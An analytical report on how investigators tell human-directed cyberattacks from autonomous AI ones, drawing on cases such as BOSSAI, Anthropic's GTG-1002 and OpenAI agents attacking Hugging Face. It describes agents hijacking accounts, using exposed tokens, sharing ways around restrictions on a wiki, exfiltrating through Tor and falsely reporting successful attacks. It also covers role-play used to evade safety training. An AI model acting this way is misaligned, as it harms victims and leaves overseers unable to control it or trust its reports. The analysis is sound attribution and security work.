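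An investigator who asked Anthropic for the account holder's name would probably have received a software developer's name rather than the attacker's. The copy of Claude had belonged to the developer, who used it on a rented server for website design and other harmless projects. Somebody compromised that server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February copied everything to a server under the attacker's control.

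The attacker later asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. In logs from two users, a résumé alone could have pointed to either of them. But the attacker also confirmed his home internet address to the agent while looking into a suspected break-in on one of his own machines. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man based in Addis Ababa.

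He clearly hoped to make money. He asked Claude to estimate what the stolen data was worth, and Claude ranked the companies by projected dollar amounts in a report titled "Goldmine". There is no confirmation in the logs that he earned anything, so an investigator who relied only on payments might have missed him.

### BOSSAI

In November 2026 the security company Acronis published *BOSSAI*, an analysis of another attacker's server, which at first looked like a badly configured development system. The report describes one operator who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The agents collected data or gained access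 at about ten organisations. Acronis was highly confident that the operator was a single person in Hualien City, Taiwan.

He had told the agents not to bother him, but they could not communicate with each other, so he pasted one agent's output into another by hand. Commercial models helped him build BOSSAI but refused to attack anyone. For the attacks, he used his own equipment to run models whose safety training somebody had removed. The companies behind the commercial models may therefore have records of how he built BOSSAI, but the record of the attacks was on his server.

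Agents' files need checking before anyone treats them as a record of what happened. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that some BOSSAI agents reported flaws that did not exist and recorded failed attacks as successes. The agents also skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, although Acronis considered it a potentially lucrative target, so the list of victims is an imperfect guide to what the operator wanted.

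Acronis could not establish his purpose beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, "presumably to monetize the activity". Taiwan's police were already investigating the case, starting with an undertaker. It came to light through a fierce clash in September between the undertaker and a bereaved family, according to the Taiwanese journalist 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*. The undertaker had no licence and allegedly told families that the authorities had sent him. The police tried to find out how he heard about deaths so quickly. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the arrests, says the police compared unusual connections to the emergency systems with records of internet use. After more than two months, this led them to three men with technical backgrounds.

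Taiwan's Investigation Bureau alleges that the three ran BOSSAI from rented servers abroad and sold data on cardiac arrests to funeral companies. If so, the sales would explain the motive, which Acronis could only guess at. The authorities name three suspects, while Acronis saw one operator. They could both be right if one man ran the server and the others did work that left no trace on it. The searches included addresses in Hualien, which fits Acronis's finding. No court has convicted anyone, and as Radar Digital points out, nothing yet shows that all three took part in every attack Acronis documented.

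The two accounts also differ on whether the attackers got into the national fire agency's system. Acronis found attempts to guess passwords for the agency's login portal but no confirmed access, while the police say the men broke in. Acronis observed the operation for 12 days, whereas the authorities date the attacks back to April, so the attackers could have got in earlier or by another route.

### People before and after an unattended attack

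Google's exploit_agent turned newly published patches into attacks without human involvement, so the evidence of people comes from the preparation and from what happened to the results.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case in *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. The system was on an exposed staging server and used several models, some commercial and some hosted locally. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, quotes a Russian comment in its configuration file, with instructions for whoever set up the system to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". A coding assistant may have written the comment, since such tools often warn people not to paste secret keys into a conversation. But the comment would still have been meant for a person with keys to enter, and an assistant would most likely write in Russian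 because its user did.

An API key is a good lead because the company that issued it can look up the account, the payment card and the IP addresses used to log in. If the key was stolen, these details belong to the victim, but the company may still be able to see when requests using the key began coming from an unfamiliar address.

There are also signs that someone stood to benefit. Stolen data was on the same server, ready for somebody to collect, and one script removed web shells that rival attackers had left on hacked sites, which makes most sense for someone who wants to keep the sites for themselves. Neither Riley nor Otto reports a sale of the data, and Google has not named a group or state. Although the attacks ran unattended, the case has an evident human builder and a probable human beneficiary, both unidentified.

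### What breaks the trail

Attackers don't need an account with a model company if they use somebody else's model, a practice known as LLMjacking. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's tool connected to it. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the tool's operators sent the honeypot their entire working prompt, with about 74 tool definitions. In it, they instructed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval, finding targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners.

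If the model had been real, its owner would have paid for the attack, and the account would have been in the owner's name. The operators would have stayed anonymous and avoided a ban. But they had to send their instructions to a stranger's machine, where the owner might have kept a copy. The prompt is good evidence of intent because it sets out a plan to make money. Symantec's researchers told Poireault that an operator can "hand the model a goal and let it work".

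A day later, the honeypot received a script from a different address. The script installed software for mining Monero, a cryptocurrency. Mining software needs a destination for its earnings, so scripts like this one can contain a wallet address or the name of a mining account. A reused wallet address may connect several infected machines to one operator without revealing who that is, because Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment.

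Other attackers make the victim pay for computing as well. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, then turned on AI services there and rented machines. In such an operation, the records of model access, computing and payment would all be in the victim's name.

Card payments can mislead in the same way. In *Session hijacked bank account drained*, cyborghound describes finding three Claude gift subscriptions that someone else had bought through cyborghound's account. If the thief resold them, the payment record would be in cyborghound's name, but the user would be a third person who might know neither cyborghound nor the thief. The thief's messages and customer list would then be more useful than the card for identifying the user.

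So-called free services can route people's requests to a machine whose owner they have no account with. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that somebody found a honeypot imitating a model service and offered it to others as part of a "free" one. A stranger's coding agent then sent the honeypot a genuine session, including file listings and working directories. The stranger didn't need an account with the honeypot's owner, but the session could still have revealed who they were, because folder names often contain a user's name.

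AI agents can also obtain resources and create misleading traces without a person's help. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a third party's test environment as their base for the attack, and that Hugging Face later recovered some of the agents' logs from that environment. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents from separate runs left each other credentials in a shared online repository. One agent signed off with a Danish name to seem more credible to a Danish-speaking programmer, and monitoring caught data leaving a test system through Tor. A human name, a shared password or the use of Tor is therefore poor evidence that a person was involved. A cryptocurrency wallet isn't conclusive either, because some AI agents that act in public have wallets associated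 with them.

Investigators can often tell these possibilities apart by working out when the intruder got the stolen access. An agent can find a password while it is running, but it cannot steal the model access it needs to start. If the theft came before the agent's first action, a person or another agent must have carried it out. In the OpenAnalysis case, the attacker took over an existing copy of Claude, and its logs show when the attacker's sessions began.

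### When finding nobody counts as evidence

Suppose investigators follow every record they can get and find no one. How strongly this suggests an AI acting alone depends on the chance, *d*, that the search would have found a person if there was one. Finding no one multiplies the odds that no person directed the attack by at most 1/(1 − *d*).

In an invented example, an investigator initially puts the chance that an AI acted alone at 5%. A search of the victim's logs and a few public registries might have a 30% chance of finding a person directing the AI, if there was one. If that search finds nobody, the chance that the AI acted alone rises only to about 7%. A search that also covers the model company's records, the staging server and the payments might have a 90% chance of finding such a person. If it finds nobody, the chance that the AI acted alone rises to about 34%, which still doesn't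 settle the matter because that explanation was so unlikely at the start.

Those figures overstate the case for the AI explanation, because they assume that an AI acting alone would leave no trail to any person. It usually would, because somebody owns the computer it runs on, pays for the model and gave it a task. In the Hugging Face case, the trail led to a well-known company. When investigators cannot find even the agent's owner, concealment or an incomplete search is a more plausible explanation than autonomy.

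The strongest evidence of an AI acting on its own is therefore a trail that leads to a person whose instructions were harmless. Investigators would want the original task, every later message to the agent and the login records of the machine where it ran. They would also have to check whether an outsider had planted an instruction in anything the agent read. If these records are complete and contain no instruction to break in, that is good evidence that the AI chose to do it.

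To confirm that an agent was running with nobody in charge, investigators would have to find its owner, or establish that the owner had died or stopped using the account. They would also have to rule out anyone else with access. A paid bill does not prove that someone was in charge, because payments may be automatic.

Uncollected ransoms and unsold data are less informative. Spies may never sell what they steal, and a criminal may fail to find a buyer or decide collecting the money is too dangerous. Stolen data may also change hands privately, as the authorities believe it did in Taiwan.

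Investigators should also consider how long they have been looking. The Taiwanese police needed more than two months to get from the undertaker to the alleged hackers, even though they started with a suspect in custody. Nobody had publicly identified the operators of exploit_agent by early December 2026, but Google had published its findings only on 16 November, so this is no reason to doubt that the operators exist.

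## What a developer's records show, and the 2025 reports of AI-run intrusions

The Taiwanese police had to work back from an undertaker to the men who allegedly ran BOSSAI. A developer that hosts the model can start with the instructions, because the agent's harness sends them to the developer's servers along with the person's messages and the results of earlier commands. Besides the model's tool calls (the commands it chose), the records may therefore include much of what the victim's machine sent back, all timestamped.

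A developer can also connect accounts that look unrelated. Logan Graham, who leads a research team at Anthropic, testified about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The group behind the campaign used many accounts, each running its own copy of Claude on part of an attack. The parts often looked harmless on their own, and the malicious pattern appeared only when Anthropic put them together. A victim would have seen only the traffic that reached its own network.

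A developer's records also make pauses easier to interpret. When an intruder stops for ten minutes, the victim has to guess why, but the developer can look up whether the model had just asked for permission, was summarising its notes or had hit an error.

But a developer sees only what passes through its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes several cases in which the company's records have large gaps. One involved a lone French-speaking hacktivist labeled GTG-50029 (GTG, for Generative Threat Group, is Anthropic's prefix for people who misuse AI). The hacktivist had agents compare findings from different AI models, so Anthropic would have had records of only Claude's share of the work. The hacktivist also ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which made the requests look like those of the keys' owners. When somebody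 uses Claude to prepare an influence operation, Anthropic can no longer track the material once it is live on other platforms.

A developer may not know whether an attack worked either. If a model writes that it has obtained an administrator's password, the record proves only that the model wrote this. Text returned by the victim's machine is better evidence, though a decoy could have produced it, and confirmation from the victim is best.

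### GTG-2002

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation, GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

There is little doubt that the criminal chose the goal. The criminal had written a file of standing instructions for every session, with a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic also published a simulated session summary to illustrate the case, in which the user asks Claude to use supplied access details to break into companies, make money from the access and then move on to the next victim.

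It is less clear how the person and Claude divided the decisions. According to the August report, Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the demands, and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But in November, Anthropic compared this operation with the later GTG-1002 and wrote that people had still been "very much in the loop" and directing the earlier operation.

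Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct every session and still let Claude set the ransom. But Anthropic's use of "strategic" changed between August, when it credited Claude with strategic decisions, and November, when it described strategy as the people's job. A reader who compared only that wording might have concluded that GTG-2002 was the more autonomous of the two.

According to the simulated summary, the user had turned off confirmations, so a person probably did not approve every command. The published account does not show whether the criminal gave a new order every few minutes or once a day. The case could therefore belong to either of two grades of human involvement, one where a person decides at approval points and one where a person only sets the task and the target.

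### How Anthropic reached 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. (CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30, which confuses targets with victims.)

In its full report, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. It bases this estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. It also argues from the amount of data Claude read, but does not publish a calculation.

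These arguments mainly count against the possibility that a person asked Claude for advice and did the work by hand. It is harder to rule out that conventional scripts ran the operation and called Claude for separate jobs, such as writing a piece of code or sorting a file. In that case, Claude would have done a lot of work without choosing the order of the steps.

Parts of the report fit that explanation. In one passage, Claude breaks attacks into tasks and hands them to other copies of itself, which would make it the planner. In another, Claude is an "execution engine within a larger automated system", while separate "orchestration logic" keeps track of the attack and moves it from one phase to the next. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built this framework and that building it was the hardest part of the system.

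At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second, then corrected this the next day.) A person consulting Claude step by step could not send requests that fast, but a script that opens many sessions at once could. Suppose each request took Claude 5.7 seconds, the median that Zhu and colleagues measured for more recent coding agents. Three requests per second would then keep about 17 copies of Claude busy at any moment (3 × 5.7), and 3,000 requests would take about 17 minutes. A group with many accounts and 30 targets could easily reach that rate, whether an agent or a script had started the sessions.

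Claude took in much more data than it wrote, which Anthropic considers a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person. But coding agents normally read far more than they write, partly because the harness usually resends the conversation with every request. An agent that makes 20 requests, writing 200 tokens each time and getting 2,000 tokens back from each command, writes 4,000 tokens in all. By its last request it has read 38,000 tokens of results, nearly ten times as much. If resent text is counted each time, it has read 418,000 tokens, more than 100 times as much as it wrote.

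A programmer repairing a website could produce the same ratios, and so could a script that gave Claude stolen files one at a time and asked for a short label for each. Anthropic gives no ratio for GTG-1002 and does not say whether it counted resent text, so outsiders cannot judge whether the figure was unusual.

People approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords on further machines, and the final choice of data to take. This is strong evidence that people controlled how far each attack went, but it doesn't show who chose the steps in between, because a script can also stop and wait for a click. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models requested approval, whereas Klein's account suggests that the framework made Claude wait. Claude would have exercised some judgement if it decided for itself when to ask, but a fixed gate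 would not have required any.

The operators role-played as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude that the work was defensive testing. This is the report's strongest evidence that people chose the goal, because they would have had no reason to deceive Claude about a goal it had chosen itself. But the deception does not support the 80 to 90% figure, since a script could have pasted the same story into every request.

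The order of the tool calls would be a better test. If Claude met something the framework's builders had not foreseen, changed its approach and followed the new lead for several steps, Claude was choosing the sequence. Anthropic describes behaviour of this kind, in which Claude worked out which stolen passwords opened which services, wrote attack code for a flaw it had found and then explored the internal network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that Claude decided in real time what to do and what data to collect.

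These accounts make it unlikely that scripts chose everything. Probably, code written by people managed the phases and Claude chose most of the steps within them. Anthropic has the records that could confirm this but has published only descriptions of them.

### What the percentage counts

Anthropic has given 80 to 90% as the AI's share of several different things. In the full report, it is the share of "tactical operations", and people account for the remaining 10 to 20% of "total effort". In the announcement, it is the share of the campaign. PC Gamer noted this difference in *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. In Graham's written testimony, it is the share of the campaign's tasks, and in his spoken statement, it is the share of work that people previously had to do.

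Two examples in the full report allow a rough check. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes on the same task. Extracting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. The human share of the time is *h*/(*h* + *a*), where *h* is the person's minutes and *a* is Claude's. Across both examples, it could range from 2/(2 + 240), or 0.8%, to 10/(10 + 60), or 14%.

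Those extremes combine the shortest review with the longest run, or the reverse. If short runs got short reviews and long runs got long ones, the human share was 3 to 5%. For the share to reach 20%, a person would have needed to spend 15 minutes reviewing a one-hour run, longer than any review in the first example.

| What is counted | Human share | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with any pairing of run and review | About 1 to 14% | The extremes of both examples |
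| Time, with longer reviews for longer runs | 3 to 5% | Shortest with shortest, longest with longest |
| Actions in the first example | 13% | 2 of the 16 listed |
| Actions in the second example | 18% | 2 of the 11 listed |
| Workers | 9% | One manager and a team of ten, Graham's estimate of what Claude replaced |
| Choices of target | 100% | People entered every target |
| Approvals to escalate | 100% | People gave every one |

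The 80 to 90% is probably a count of tasks, because counting actions gives results within Anthropic's range and Graham also spoke of tasks. But the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. The first example groups Claude's 14 actions under five headings. If each heading counts as one task, people did two of seven tasks, or 29%.

None of these counts includes the time it took to build the framework. Suppose, hypothetically, that one programmer spent four 40-hour weeks building it, Claude then worked for four hours on each of 30 targets, and a person reviewed each target for ten minutes. People would have worked 165 hours and Claude 120, making the human share 58%. That share would fall with each new target, because the group had to build the framework only once.

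The short reviews are also hard to reconcile with the quality of Claude's work. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything carefully, and two to ten minutes is not long to check several hours of unreliable work. They may have done some of the checking outside Claude, by testing passwords in another window or discussing the results with colleagues. In Anthropic's records, an hour of this could look like inactivity.

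An attribution report would do better to describe the division of work instead of giving the percentage. In this case, people chose the targets, built the framework and approved each escalation, and Claude carried out most of the steps between approvals.

### What outsiders could not check

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. According to PC Gamer, he also asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, stonewalling and hallucinations. But the 90% was the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded, and it failed against most of the targets. The role-play also helps explain why Claude did not refuse. Tentler's request for logs is harder to answer, because other researchers cannot repeat Anthropic's analysis without them.

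The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these are details, such as the tools or computers used in an attack, that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has attacked them. Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other AI developers.

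Private sharing partly answers Beaumont's objection, since it lets some outsiders look for the campaign in their own records. But even a complete set of indicators would not settle how autonomous Claude was. An address can identify the group's server, but a reviewer would need prompts and tool calls to tell whether Claude or a person chose each command. According to Graham's written testimony, Anthropic also shared the results of its investigation with other AI developers, but neither Graham nor Klein mentions sharing prompts or tool calls. It is reasonable not to publish prompts that fooled a model, because others could reuse them, but an independent reviewer could still read them in confidence.

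The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* compares Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity published in October 2025. Volexity had high confidence that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. It cited the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns, but acknowledged that no single item was conclusive. It also published indicators. Volexity's finding is easier to check than Anthropic's but more modest, since it concerns help from AI and not autonomy. Volexity did not have the group's prompts, so it could hardly have gone further.

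Other critics thought the attack too ordinary to deserve the attention. Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise wrote that Anthropic's report mostly packaged familiar trends, and Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. This objection concerns the campaign's novelty, not whether a person or the AI chose the steps, because an agent can run old tools as well as new ones.

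In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, considers the case closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, and thinks existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but the AI's role in coordinating them new. Scripts could have done the scanning, but reading an unfamiliar company's databases and sorting the contents by intelligence value, as Anthropic says Claude did, would have required a model to interpret the text.

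Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the case but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Answers would do more to establish how autonomous Claude was than a list of server addresses or an argument about motives, such as the researcher Daniel Card's remark, quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, that the report was a marketing stunt.

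The case has since appeared in official sources, but without much new evidence. MITRE's ATT&CK database entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites a single reference for almost every technique, and its wording closely follows Anthropic's report. An investigator should count the report, the testimony, the ATT&CK entry and the news coverage as one source.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK also lets readers compare GTG-1002 with a much larger group of cases. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, which gave them 13,873 observations. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

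GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so no one could have identified the most autonomous operation from the lists of techniques alone. Knowing which tool each account used would not have helped either, because 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, and risk scores were about the same whether people used an agent or ordinary chat.

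The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more people asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring also gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, which is partly why accounts involving it have higher scores.

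The increase is limited evidence of growing autonomy, because a person who directs Claude through every step of a destructive attack could also get a high score. An agent that runs unattended could get a low score if it does little damage. All the accounts in the study were found by searching for malicious users, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often an agent with a harmless task turns to hacking.

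### GTG-20006 and the operations of 2026

By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating the attack in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

GTG-20006 was a Russian-speaking espionage operation whose methods and targets fitted those of a state-backed group. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group, and says one operator used the online name JackPoterz. More than 20 organisations, mainly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, appeared in its plans, reconnaissance or live attacks. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that all of them were hit, but Anthropic's count includes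 organisations that the group may only have studied.

Agents did much of the routine work. They checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Other automated workflows registered domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. In the phishing work, the operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instruction files.

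This resembles a supervisor with a staff of agents, but the amount of supervision varied across the operation. The agents that rebuilt malware had a standing task and chose their own steps. In the intrusions, a person made each targeting decision while Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved through networks. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files with nobody involved. Those jobs may have needed no model while they ran, because an ordinary script can renew access on a timetable.

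A victim whose files left the network at three in the morning might therefore have suspected an agent acting alone, when in fact a timer had started a script. Anthropic could see both the person's edits to the instructions and the agents' work, so it could report what each did. Some of its descriptions of cases are still hard to check. In a theft linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, the thieves took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations' cloud systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", but again doesn't explain what it counted.

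Severe damage is not a sign of high autonomy either. In several of the most serious compromises that Anthropic describes, a person directed every step. One group in the report, GTG-10007, used thirteen agents to collect publicly accessible documents on a schedule with no person in the loop, while its operators took a direct part in break-ins.

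## Who gains from overstating or understating AI autonomy

Most public claims about AI autonomy come from parties with a stake in them, and the same party may gain from overstating autonomy in one case and understating it in another. For example, when Anthropic writes that agents did nearly all the work in a theft, outsiders can't verify the claim, and Anthropic makes and sells such agents. Some of the motives in the table are well documented, but others, especially those of governments, are mostly inferred.

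| Party | Gain from calling an act autonomous | Gain from denying it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Advertises a capable model; supports a case for regulation | Less risk of lawsuits, investigations and new rules |
| Security vendor | A new threat that calls for new products | Existing products and services look sufficient |
| Victim | Losing to an unprecedented attacker looks less like carelessness | A person or company to sue or prosecute |
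| Attacker | A fearsome reputation, or an excuse if caught | Less attention, and credit for the skill |
| Government | Grounds for new rules; a way to disown its own operation | A foreign state or gang to blame |
| Researcher | Attention, and support for policies such as a pause | A name for sober judgement; good relations with developers |

### Anthropic's correction

Anthropic's publications on GTG-1002 reflect several of a developer's motives. In its announcement of 13 November 2025, Anthropic admitted that spies had used prompts to get around Claude's safety training. It also wrote that attackers could now use such systems to do the work of teams of experienced hackers, and it advised security teams to try AI for defence. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected the claims were marketing, or an attempt to feed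 fears about an AI race between the US and China.

A day later, Anthropic added a note to the announcement saying it had changed the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was hundreds of times too high. In the full report, Anthropic gave the rate as "multiple operations per second", so whoever wrote the plain-language announcement probably garbled a correct figure.

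Nothing suggests that the mistake was deliberate, and Anthropic corrected it quickly and publicly. But the mistake made the story more dramatic and exaggerated the tempo, which was one of Anthropic's main arguments for the AI's autonomy. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, and Anthropic did not change its 80 to 90% estimate.

Anthropic's claim that the case "probably reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models" deserves more suspicion than the wrong number. When it made the claim in November 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, and the claim extended an embarrassing finding to its competitors. Later campaigns with other companies' models do make it plausible.

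### What OpenAI disclosed about May 2026

A developer has more reason to say little when its own agents misbehave, because it has no malicious customer to blame. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions that 15 US states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be preserved, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.

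In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described what its agents had done at Hugging Face in May, two months before the main attack. On 13 May, an agent with web access was looking for a missing protein file. It searched Hugging Face for the file using a Hugging Face user's access token that was already exposed on the internet.

According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, reported evidence in September that the agents had also compromised two user accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, starting on the same day. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were mapping or testing the network for a way in. They found no sign that the probing had succeeded or that it was part of the July attack.

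Researchers from the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, where the agents shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions.

| Activity in May | In OpenAI's August report? |
|---|---|
| 13 May: an agent uses one exposed token to look for a file | Yes |
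| 13 May: agents use two hijacked accounts to send unusual files | No |
| From 24 May: agents post on DSEwiki | No |
| 26 May: agents find six exposed tokens, write to Hugging Face and set up web proxies there | Yes |

In response to Wiedermann-Moeller's findings, OpenAI's spokesman said the company had disclosed the 13 May event in its report. OpenAI had disclosed the search for the file, but not the second account or the uploads. It also dated the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform" to 26 May. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, agents had sent files to Hugging Face 13 days earlier.

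OpenAI may not have known. Claims Journal cites two people familiar with a separate incident, at the software repository RubyGems, who said OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity. The word "confirmed" in OpenAI's report also leaves open the possibility that OpenAI had missed earlier writes.

Someone at OpenAI very probably knew about the wiki two months before the August report omitted it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that the first visits from internet addresses connected with OpenAI came on 21 June, that the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, and that visits came from 33 such addresses on 26 June. The visits do not show how many senior people knew.

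In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite four people who said that legal advisers and others inside OpenAI had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident" and said the wiki did not belong in a report on Hugging Face because the two were unrelated. Willison considers the denial quite narrow but also thinks a cover-up would make no sense.

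On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the wiki incident. It said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, largely as a research question, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company adds that it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. This explanation may be sincere, but it is also convenient, because a company can choose when to publish research but often has a duty to tell the victims of a security incident.

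In the week of its August report, OpenAI helped rally more than 100 companies behind an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so it was not trying to hide the general danger. But a developer can gain from publicity about what AI agents in general might do and still prefer not to list everything its own agents did.

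### The withdrawn 80 percent figure

Security vendors can gain from overstating AI autonomy, because fear of a new kind of attack helps to sell defences. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) is subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of its four authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two were from Safe Security, which sells AI-based security products.

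The claim grew as others repeated it. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered 80.83% of some 2,800 ransomware incidents, and that attackers were deploying agents able to run whole campaigns autonomously. Even a correct count of gangs that use AI would reveal little about whether people or AI chose the steps in an attack.

The count was poorly supported. According to Techzine, specialists could not tell how the researchers had determined that AI was involved, and critics noticed references to malware that had been inactive for years. Kevin Beaumont, who also challenged Anthropic's report, thought the paper resembled marketing. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. The school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

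Security vendors differ in how much they emphasize AI autonomy. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Trend Micro argued that agents move so fast that "the defense itself has to be agentic". Truesec, another security company, questioned the story of dangerous rogue agents and pointed out that OpenAI had apparently let its agent work on a hacking problem for days without human supervision. Both could be right about the facts, because an agent can choose a harmful target while the people responsible for it are careless. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos told TechRadar that GTG-1002 presented defenders with nothing new except a shorter time to react. A company with established products would also benefit if customers believed this.

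### Attackers, victims and governments

In *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, DeBolt (2026) writes that some criminals exaggerate their use of AI to sell a service or build a reputation, while others use it quietly. So neither an attacker's claims about using AI nor their silence is reliable evidence of how much they used it.

A person caught with an agent's files might instead claim to have given it a harmless task. There seems to be no documented case of an intruder escaping blame this way, but the excuse has become more believable since OpenAI's agents turned a test into an attack. Investigators can check this claim against the agent's instructions and what the person did afterwards. For example, the man who used a stolen copy of Claude asked it what the stolen data was worth, which would be hard to explain if the agent had taken the data against his wishes.

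Victims may want to describe their attacker as extraordinary, but they also need someone to hold responsible, and they cannot sue an AI agent. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki, told Reuters that people should not blame the AI, because it was only doing what it was created to do. He said OpenAI had not contacted him, although the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

Politicians can use an autonomous attack to argue for rules they already wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI's handling of questions from Congress proved the need for mandatory disclosure. A government could also blame a runaway agent for an operation the government itself ordered, though nobody has publicly documented such a case.

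### Why a motive does not make a claim false

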